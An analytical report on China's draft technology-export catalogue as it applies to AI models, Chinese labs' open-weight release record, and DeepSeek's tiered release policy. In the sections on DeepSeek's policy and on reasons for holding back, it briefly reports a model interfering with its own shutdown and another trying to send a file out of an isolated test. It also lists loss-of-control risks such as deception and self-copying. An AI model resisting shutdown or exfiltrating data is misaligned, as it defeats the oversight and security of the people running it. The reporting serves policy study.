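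A company registers on a MOFCOM website and reports the technology's sender, recipient, destination and purpose, and the value of the deal. The company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. This is quick, but a lab could easily misjudge whether its model is among the world's ten best, especially in a month with several releases.

Publishing weights under a licence like MIT gives people abroad permission to use the technology, so it probably counts as licensing. But these questions suit a sale better than an open release, because the lab can't tell officials much about who will receive the weights.

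Registration is temporary and ends when the revised catalogue takes effect. Companies will then need licences for restricted technology. But MOFCOM's spokesperson promised automatic licences for several kinds of AI export, including open-source releases, computing centres that Chinese companies own and run abroad, joint research using foreign resources, and having chips made overseas. These companies could export almost as soon as they reported what they were doing.

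An automatic licence presumably helps only with restricted technology. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who took part in discussions of the draft, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies could apply to export restricted technologies but could not export prohibited ones. A lab therefore couldn't publish a model trained on core data by calling it open source.

The two promises on open release and chipmaking reverse the proposals the Financial Times described in July. Liu Hongmei and her colleague Liu Jing said that some limits had changed since an early version and that the published draft reflected many of the companies' requests. The companies probably won concessions, though the ban on downloads may always have been just one of several options.

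### Five cases

The table applies the draft to five ways a Chinese model might reach people abroad. The third column relies mainly on the answers MOFCOM's spokesperson gave on 16 October.

| Case | Register now? | Once the list is final |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign company uses a model through an API | No | Not covered |
| A foreign company downloads weights that are already public | No | Not covered |
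| A lab publishes a new model that contains restricted technology | Probably | Automatic licence |
| A lab puts a restricted model on its own cloud servers abroad | Probably, if it licenses the model to a foreign subsidiary | Covered, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
| A lab installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Yes, if it licenses the model to the customer | Covered, and needs an ordinary licence |

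The main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. When a programmer in Brazil uses Kimi through an API, the weights stay on the provider's servers and the provider sends only the answers abroad. MOFCOM treats websites, apps and online business software the same way. But to answer Brazilian requests from its own servers in São Paulo, Moonshot would first have to move the weights there, which would put it in the fourth case.

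The rules don't cover weights that are already public, such as Kimi K3's, because the technology is in the public domain, meaning here that anyone can get it. The developer can still own the copyright and set licence terms. The exemption wouldn't automatically cover an improved version. K3.1 Pro was developed from K3, but its weights were new, so publishing them was a new release.

The last case is the strictest. If a bank in Jakarta asks a Chinese lab to install a restricted model in the bank's data centre, the lab must apply for a licence, which MOFCOM could refuse. Small versions that run on a customer's own device are not covered, though the spokesperson didn't say how small they have to be.

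Under these rules, a lab would need an ordinary licence to give a model to one known bank, but would get an automatic licence to publish its weights for everyone. It could even avoid the ordinary licence by publishing the weights first and then installing them for the bank, since the technology would by then be public. If officials mainly wanted to keep dangerous models away from criminals, it would make more sense to apply the stricter rule to open release, because a single bank is much easier to check than thousands of anonymous downloads.

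The order makes more sense if officials want to keep the benefits of open release while watching private deals that could move Chinese technology into foreign hands. Their other actions in 2026 fit this explanation. In April the planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. In June the government tightened its rules on overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data.

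### DeepSeek, MiniMax and the wait for final rules

Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and had since completed open releases and licensing for use abroad. If that is correct, registration took less than a week. The account did not say which products were involved or give other details, and it was trying to calm fears that China was closing its AI industry. Its report is useful evidence of how the government wanted companies to see the rules, but weaker evidence of how the rules will work in a difficult case.

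ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) says that the companies registered AI models and calls the result an approval. Yuyuan Tantian mentioned open-sourcing but not models, and it didn't call the registration an approval. Registering a transfer is different from getting permission for it. DeepSeek published its DeepInfer software on 20 October, so its registration may have been for that software.

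Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in the world, was a bigger test of the new system. It is built on K3, so it should also be well above the draft's size limit. Moonshot published it on 4 November, while registration was in force and the consultation was still open. The system did not prevent the release, whether or not Moonshot registered.

The consultation closed eleven days later. The ministries don't appear to have published a final catalogue by early December, but the delay is weak evidence of their intentions, because an earlier revision took about a year. MOFCOM published that draft at the end of 2022 and the final version on 21 December 2023, according to Han Kun's *因时而变* (2024). At that pace, the AI rules would arrive in the autumn of 2027, and companies would have to keep registering until then.

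In the earlier revision, the ministries narrowed or clarified several new entries on advanced technology after comments from industry. They might do the same now for the 2-trillion-weight limit, which will cover more models if model sizes keep growing. MOFCOM says it will remove technologies that are no longer advanced.

### Routine management or something more?

MOFCOM says the revision is a regular part of managing technology trade and isn't aimed at any country. It has revised the catalogue several times since 2001, and the draft also includes solar panels and gene therapy, which makes it look less like a campaign on AI. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States, the European Union and Japan manage technology exports too. He also said the catalogue could stop others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technologies.

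But the ministry uses the word "routine" for very different changes. It described the 2023 revision in much the same way, though that revision cut the catalogue from 164 entries to 134. The new draft would add 40 entries, and its temporary registration rule applies before the consultation has finished. Yuyuan Tantian was more open about the purpose, saying it was less to control a few technologies than to build the state's ability to manage technology trade. That would let officials block particular transfers and give China more say in international rules.

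The draft may also give the government a tool to use later, as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke suggested. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports Reuters' view that the draft could let companies keep expanding abroad while giving the government more oversight. If officials wanted to stop a release, they could remove open-source releases from the cases that get automatic licences. Companies would already know the procedure, and officials would know who had exported what.

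Webster points out that the Chinese government can already stop a company from publishing weights without a licensing system, by legal or other means. An official could probably block DeepSeek's next model with a phone call. But a licensing system would make intervention more regular and give companies clearer notice of which models might cause trouble. It would also help fill the procedural gap that Trivium identified in July.

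A third view is that the draft is a first step toward tiered governance. Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher at an industry website, told Global Times that the draft already sorts technologies into tiers by prohibiting some models and restricting others. MOFCOM's spokesperson also described the automatic licences as a form of tiered management. The State Council had called for a tiered approach in June, and legal scholars had discussed one for open-source technology at the May roundtable.

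The October draft's tiers depend mostly on data, size and use. The draft includes the export controls from the roundtable proposal but not the security assessment. The announcement does not list test results among the registration requirements, and a lab could get an automatic licence to publish a model that readily helps with cyberattacks. In July, Schaefer expected safety tests to be introduced, but they would have to come through another rule or a later version of this one.

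Yuyuan Tantian makes an argument that could support such a rule. It says testing a model costs far less than training one, so governments and outside researchers can check models they couldn't afford to build, and open weights make this easier. That is true of many tests, but officials could stop a dangerous release only if they saw the results before the weights were public.

Of the three views, the view of the draft as a lever has the best support. The draft would do little to slow open releases now, but it would give officials an established procedure if they changed their minds. It is too early to say whether officials will add real safety tiers. The draft also fits Webster's judgement, written two months before it appeared, that Beijing had not made up its mind. Officials kept open release and added a control, and Xi had asked for both.

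Webster expects the government to restrict releases only if it sees a risk that it can't reduce in other ways and that outweighs the economic and diplomatic benefits. A cyber disaster that people trace to a Chinese model could prompt such restrictions, and he thinks it could damage China's reputation much as accusations over Covid did. He cites Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, who thinks a major incident could lead Beijing to stop the most advanced open releases. Webster adds that Beijing might still allow the rest, and officials could use the thresholds in the October draft to decide which releases to stop.

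## Are Chinese labs starting to hold back their strongest models?

Chinese labs are not generally holding back their strongest models. The leading startups kept publishing theirs in 2026, though Moonshot and Z.ai began waiting up to two weeks first. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed in November 2026 without any order from Beijing, but it had already kept several earlier flagships closed. On 3 December, DeepSeek described for the first time the conditions under which it would not publish a model's weights, and gave safety as its reason. Revenue best explains why some models stayed closed, while safety explains some of the delays at Moonshot and Z.ai.

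### The record since 2025

The table covers the main flagships of seven companies and leaves out small models and minor updates. The delay runs from the day a developer first offered a model to the day it published the weights.

| Developer | Model | First offered | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | Closed |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 (largest open version) | April 2025 | Open at launch |
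| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.6 (strongest version) | 2026, before August | Closed |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 (largest version) | Summer 2026 | Open in August, after a short delay |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Closed |
| DeepSeek | R1 | January 2025 | Open at launch |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 | December 2025 | Open at launch |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | April 2026 | Open at launch |
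| Moonshot | Kimi K1.5 | January 2025 | Closed |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Open at launch |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Open after 11 days |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | Open after 12 days |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | Open at launch |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Open after 3 days |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Open after 2 weeks |
| MiniMax | M1 | June 2025 | Open at launch |
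| MiniMax | M2 | October 2025 | Open at launch |
| ByteDance | Doubao flagships, from 1.5 Pro | January 2025 onwards | Closed |
| Baidu | Ernie 4.5 | March 2025 | Open after 106 days |
| Baidu | Ernie 5.0 | November 2025 | Closed at launch |

All the closed models except Moonshot's Kimi K1.5 come from Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu, which can each sell a hosted model through a large cloud or app business. Moonshot announced Kimi K1.5 on the day DeepSeek published R1. Baidu changed course in 2025 and opened Ernie 4.5, but it then launched that model's successor as a hosted service, so the change did not commit it to opening its best models.

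The startups have mainly changed when they release their weights. In 2025 they usually published them when they announced the model. DeepSeek still did this with V4 in April 2026, but Z.ai's delay grew from three days to two weeks, and Moonshot waited 11 days and then 12. A two-week wait makes little difference to most people who want to download a model, and the delay alone doesn't show whether the developer wanted time for safety checks or for sales.

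### Did Qwen4-Max break with earlier practice?

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without open weights on 16 November, five days after opening a limited preview. This was a return to its earlier practice. Alibaba had usually sold access to its top model and given away weaker ones, and it kept Qwen2.5-Max, Qwen3-Max and the strongest version of Qwen3.6 on its own servers. Qwen3.8 was an exception, because people could download its largest version from August, although the downloadable version handled only text. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasted the closed weights with earlier Qwen flagships, which is right about Qwen3.8 but wrong about the other three models.

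The model's size doesn't explain the decision, because Qwen4-Max and the largest Qwen3.8 both have 2.4 trillion weights. Qwen4-Max probably wasn't too capable to release, either. Alibaba said it beat Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 at coding, but the company's own charts show mixed results. Stan reports that it scored 75.7 on the coding test DeepSWE, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2, but only 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 59.6 for Opus 5.5 and 67.2 for Kimi K3.1. Moonshot's own results put Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 almost level, so the two companies probably ran the test differently, but Qwen4-Max is well behind in either case. Anyone could already download K3.1 Pro, so Alibaba was holding back a model that did worse than a public one on at least one important test.

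Alibaba did emphasise safety at the launch. It said it had kept training data on defensive work, such as finding and fixing software flaws, removed data meant to improve attacks, and added training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These measures change the weights themselves, so they would have been especially useful in an open release.

The Chinese news site 观察者网 reports in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that Alibaba and Tencent had recently promised to reduce their advanced models' hacking ability so that open releases would be safer. A company that planned to keep all its strong models closed would have less need to do this.

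### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December

DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risk" in the transparency section of its website on the evening of 3 December. It had removed the file by the next day, according to 观察者网, which relied on copies saved by others and gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have wanted to correct the text, or it may have been surprised by the reaction, since many developers took the document as a sign that the company would stop publishing models. The removal makes the policy's status less certain, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek has dropped the policy.

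DeepSeek treats hosting a model and publishing its weights as separate decisions. A model that it approves for its app and API doesn't automatically qualify for open release, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains. For both decisions, DeepSeek looks at four kinds of risk:

- Cyberattacks, especially the ability to carry them out on a large scale.
- Chemical and biological risks, meaning help with designing, developing, obtaining, releasing or spreading a weapon.
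- Harmful manipulation, such as persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or influencing someone who makes important decisions.
- Loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The newspaper 新京报, in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026), adds that DeepSeek includes self-copying, self-improvement, deception, seeking power and resisting changes to the model's goals.

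In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk enough. A model may be able to deceive people without being inclined to, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

Whether a model's protections are sufficient depends on how people will get it, so DeepSeek switches off its service's guardrails when it tests every model it plans to release openly. A model could fail as a download even if it would pass as a hosted service with the same weights.

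DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models available through an API. It compares them separately in each of the four areas and ignores the model's overall ranking, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The comparison puts the model in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
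|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, protective measures, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a recorded safety margin, and the ethics committee's approval |

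The red-line analysis estimates how close the model is to posing an unacceptable danger. DeepSeek uses the red lines from version 2.0 of the framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. 观察者网 says there are five kinds of red line across the four areas. Each depends on where a model runs, who poses the threat and what the model would enable them to do.

For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritizes protections that still work after release, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, but not filters on its own servers. A staged release could follow Moonshot's approach with K3, which was offered as a hosted service before its weights were released. If the remaining risk is still unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

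The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The committee approves L2 and L3 releases, reviews major changes to the policy and receives reports on serious incidents.

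### How one model can fall into three tiers

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a new model and gives it a dangerous-ability score out of 100 in each area. All the scores here are invented.

| Risk area | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 55 | 70 | 60 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 50 | 65 | 45 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 60 | 62 | 64 | L3 |
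| Loss of control | 40 | 58 | 38 | L1 |

The new model beats every closed rival at manipulation, so DeepSeek could not publish the weights until it had shown a safety margin in that area. In an overall ranking, though, the model would look like an ordinary open release, because it averages about 52, almost the same as the open models' 51 and far below the closed models' 64.

In the meantime, DeepSeek could host the model, filter out requests for mass propaganda and close the accounts of people who kept trying. It could also retrain the model. If this cut the manipulation score to 61, the model would drop to L2 in that area, but the committee would still have to approve the release. To release the model without approval, DeepSeek would have to bring the manipulation score below 60 and the cyberattack score below 55.

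Grading each area separately makes sense, because the best model overall isn't always the most dangerous one, as GLM-5.3 showed in hacking.

Loss of control is harder to grade by comparing abilities. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro often interfered with its own shutdown but had little ability to copy or improve itself. A tier based on ability could therefore be low despite the model's worrying tendency. DeepSeek does test for tendencies, but it is unclear how much a bad result would affect the tier.

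### A rival can lower the tier

The tiers depend on what other companies have released, so a model can move to a lower tier without becoming safer. Scores from ExploitBench, the test of writing browser exploits, show how this could have happened in the summer of 2026. Suppose DeepSeek had already adopted its policy and had a model that scored 40%.

At the start of August, Kimi K3 scored 32%, the highest of the open models tested, while the closed GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. DeepSeek's model would then have been in L2 for cyberattacks, so DeepSeek would have needed a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. At the end of the month, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4%. After that, the same DeepSeek model would have been in L1, where neither requirement applies.

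The marginal-risk argument supports this, because attackers could already download GLM-5.3. But the comparison doesn't show whether either model is too dangerous. Suppose the red line were equivalent to a score of 50%. After GLM-5.3 came out, a new model scoring 52% would have been over the line but still in L1, where DeepSeek doesn't require a red-line analysis, though the ordinary assessment might catch the problem.

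This matters more if some labs are less careful than others. Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba don't have to follow DeepSeek's policy, and any of them can raise the level below which DeepSeek applies its ordinary checks. DeepSeek can raise it too, because if it publishes an L2 model after a thorough review, its next model falls in L1 as long as it is slightly weaker. The threshold for L3 also rises whenever an American company releases a better closed model.

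DeepSeek has recognised part of this problem. 智东西 reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) that its assessors must record both the danger a release adds by itself and its contribution to the cumulative danger. They must also record how severe and how likely the harm is, and how uncertain they are. These records could help them notice when several small increases add up to a large one. But the tier still determines whether the release needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval.

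For now, the policy will probably keep few DeepSeek models closed. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the best open model was six to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking, so L3 is some way off in that area. DeepSeek would also have to at least match GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro, both strong open models, in a risk area before the stricter checks applied there.

### Who makes the judgement?

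ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek relies on experts' judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits. This can help, because a single score may miss a danger that an expert would notice. But it leaves a lot of room to disagree about which model is stronger. Qwen4-Max, for example, was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding test and well behind it on another. If DeepSeek's next model had similarly mixed results on hacking tests, staff could reasonably put it in either L1 or L2, and only L2 would involve the committee.

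DeepSeek keeps the teams that test models separate from those that release them, which should make it easier to report bad news. But the committee that approves releases has conflicts of interest, because it includes people from the model and product teams, who may have worked on the model for months. Outside experts attend only if the committee invites them.

With each new general-purpose model, DeepSeek will publish a model card, a document that describes the model. In it, DeepSeek will confirm that it evaluated the model under the policy, summarise the results, including any from external testers, and give its reasons for the release. This is a clear improvement on December 2025, when DeepSeek released V3.2 without reporting any safety tests. But the company doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model, so readers could learn that DeepSeek considered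 the margin sufficient without being able to check how large it was.

The tests without guardrails may also make open models look safer than they are, because a determined attacker would fine-tune the model to remove its refusals too. Testing a model fine-tuned in this way would be more realistic, but none of the press accounts mentions that DeepSeek would do so.

智东西 reports that DeepSeek's licence and acceptable-use terms will cover the harms in the four areas. DeepSeek has released its main models under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict harmful uses, so it would need either separate terms or a different licence.

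Both Liu (刘) and Guancha (观察者网) ask what will happen when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek itself wrote the policy, decides whether it has complied, and can change the rules. It doesn't answer to an outside regulator on these points, because the government's October draft doesn't require safety tests before an open release.

### Why DeepSeek still wants to publish weights

In an undated description of its models, DeepSeek says it is "adhering to an open-source approach". It repeats this commitment in the December policy and says it wants to manage the risks of release while keeping the benefits. It doesn't see openness itself as a risk.

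The company argues that published weights speed up research, support economic innovation and let outsiders check how a model behaves. Organisations that run the model themselves can keep control of their data. They can also adapt it to defend their systems, so they depend less on any one provider. Defenders' use of GLM-5.2 that summer supports the point about defence.

These are reasonable arguments for open models in general, but they are weaker arguments for publishing the most dangerous ones, because a hospital that wants to keep its records private doesn't need the world's best hacking model. Under its tiers, DeepSeek could publish most of its models and still keep an exceptional one on its own servers.

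The policy also fits Gao Xi's remark at Wuzhen a month earlier that DeepSeek was studying how to limit some of its open models' abilities. That autumn, OpenAI said it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, according to 刘. DeepSeek's policy covers risks throughout a model's life, but its most specific new limits apply to release rather than training.

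### Four explanations for holding back

Labs might keep a model closed, or delay releasing its weights, to earn more money, because of how much computing power they have, because the government wants them to, or because the model is dangerous. We should expect different things from labs depending on the reason.

| Explanation | Who should hold back | When | Which models | Reasons they should give |
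|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Companies with a cloud business or popular app | When rival hosts would take their customers | The strongest, while smaller ones stay open | Commercial ones, or none |
| Compute | Companies with enough chips to serve their own users | When their capacity grows or a model becomes cheaper to run | Those they can serve themselves | Capacity or cost |
| State pressure | Most leading labs | After the July talks or the October draft | Those above the draft's thresholds | Compliance, or none |
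| Safety | Whoever has the most dangerous model | After worrying tests or incidents | The best at hacking or biology, whatever their size | Misuse or loss of control |

Revenue is the motive that best fits the record. Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu can all sell hosted models to customers they already have, and they account for nearly all the closed flagships. On 4 December, 18 days after launching Qwen4-Max, Alibaba released the weights of a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, according to TechNode. Judging by its name, the smaller model has 35 billion weights, about 1.5% as many as Qwen4-Max. This is what a company would do if it wanted developers to start with a free model and pay for the best one later.

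Alibaba has no competing hosts for Qwen4-Max, but it charges only $4.50 per million output tokens, less than a third of what Moonshot charges for K3. Alibaba may care more about attracting customers to its cloud than about making money on each token.

Revenue can also explain why Alibaba opened Qwen3.8, since the licence required large hosts to share their income. It is a somewhat weak explanation for withholding a model because it explains releasing one equally well. Alibaba may have concluded that the fees were too small, but it hasn't published any figures. In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues warned that it was unclear whether the companies' ways of making money from open models would last.

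Compute explains some of the same pattern, because the companies with large clouds also have more chips. Moonshot needed other hosts to meet the demand for K3. It had promised the weights before the shortage appeared, though it may have seen the problem coming. Alibaba can serve far more users itself, and Qwen4-Max makes this easier. On Alibaba's internal Work360 test, the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max. If the computing needed fell by the same proportion, the same chips could do more than two and a half times as many tasks.

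But compute doesn't fully explain which models the labs open. ByteDance kept its best models closed even as demand for Doubao grew enormously, while DeepSeek released V4's weights on launch day, although Liang Wenfeng has long complained about a shortage of chips. The companies may also have chosen differently because they make money in different ways.

State pressure is a weaker explanation. After Reuters reported in July that officials were discussing limits on foreign access, the labs released some of their strongest open models yet. Moonshot published K3 less than three weeks later, and Alibaba and Z.ai followed in August. At the Shanghai conference that month, leaders of labs other than Alibaba told Asia Society visitors that the government hadn't pressed them to close their models. They might not have told foreigners if it had, but their releases that summer support their account.

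The October draft came after those conversations, so its effect has to be checked separately. Moonshot published the 2.8-trillion-weight K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after the draft appeared. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max less than two weeks later and kept it closed. Both models are above the draft's threshold of 2 trillion weights, so the threshold alone can't explain why only one stayed closed. Alibaba was already keeping Max models closed in January 2025. Officials could have put private pressure on Alibaba over Qwen4-Max, but there is no public evidence of it.

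Safety best explains why Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, since it spent that time on the model's safeguards. The model was much smaller than K3 but had dangerous abilities, which fits that explanation. Moonshot also removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro before publishing it. Despite their safety concerns, both labs released the weights.

They explain Qwen4-Max less well. Stan reports that in October the Canadian AI company Cohere said Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open Alibaba model, had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. This may have made Alibaba more careful, but that model was not the flagship, and Alibaba published another small model in December. Keeping only its largest model closed would have been an odd way to prevent a repeat.

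DeepSeek's policy came out eight days after Concordia AI's report on how often V4-Pro interfered with its own shutdown. DeepSeek had commissioned that report and had probably started work on the policy before it was published, so the report is unlikely to have been the only cause. The policy is the strongest evidence that a leading Chinese lab will consider keeping a model closed because of its dangers. So far, DeepSeek hasn't announced that it has kept any model closed for that reason.

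If DeepSeek does hold back a model, outsiders may find it hard to tell why. The company now has outside investors and may one day have a model that is worth much more as a hosted service than as an open release. It could put that model in L3, keep the analysis private and say that the safety margin was too small, whether that was true or it only wanted to protect its revenue.
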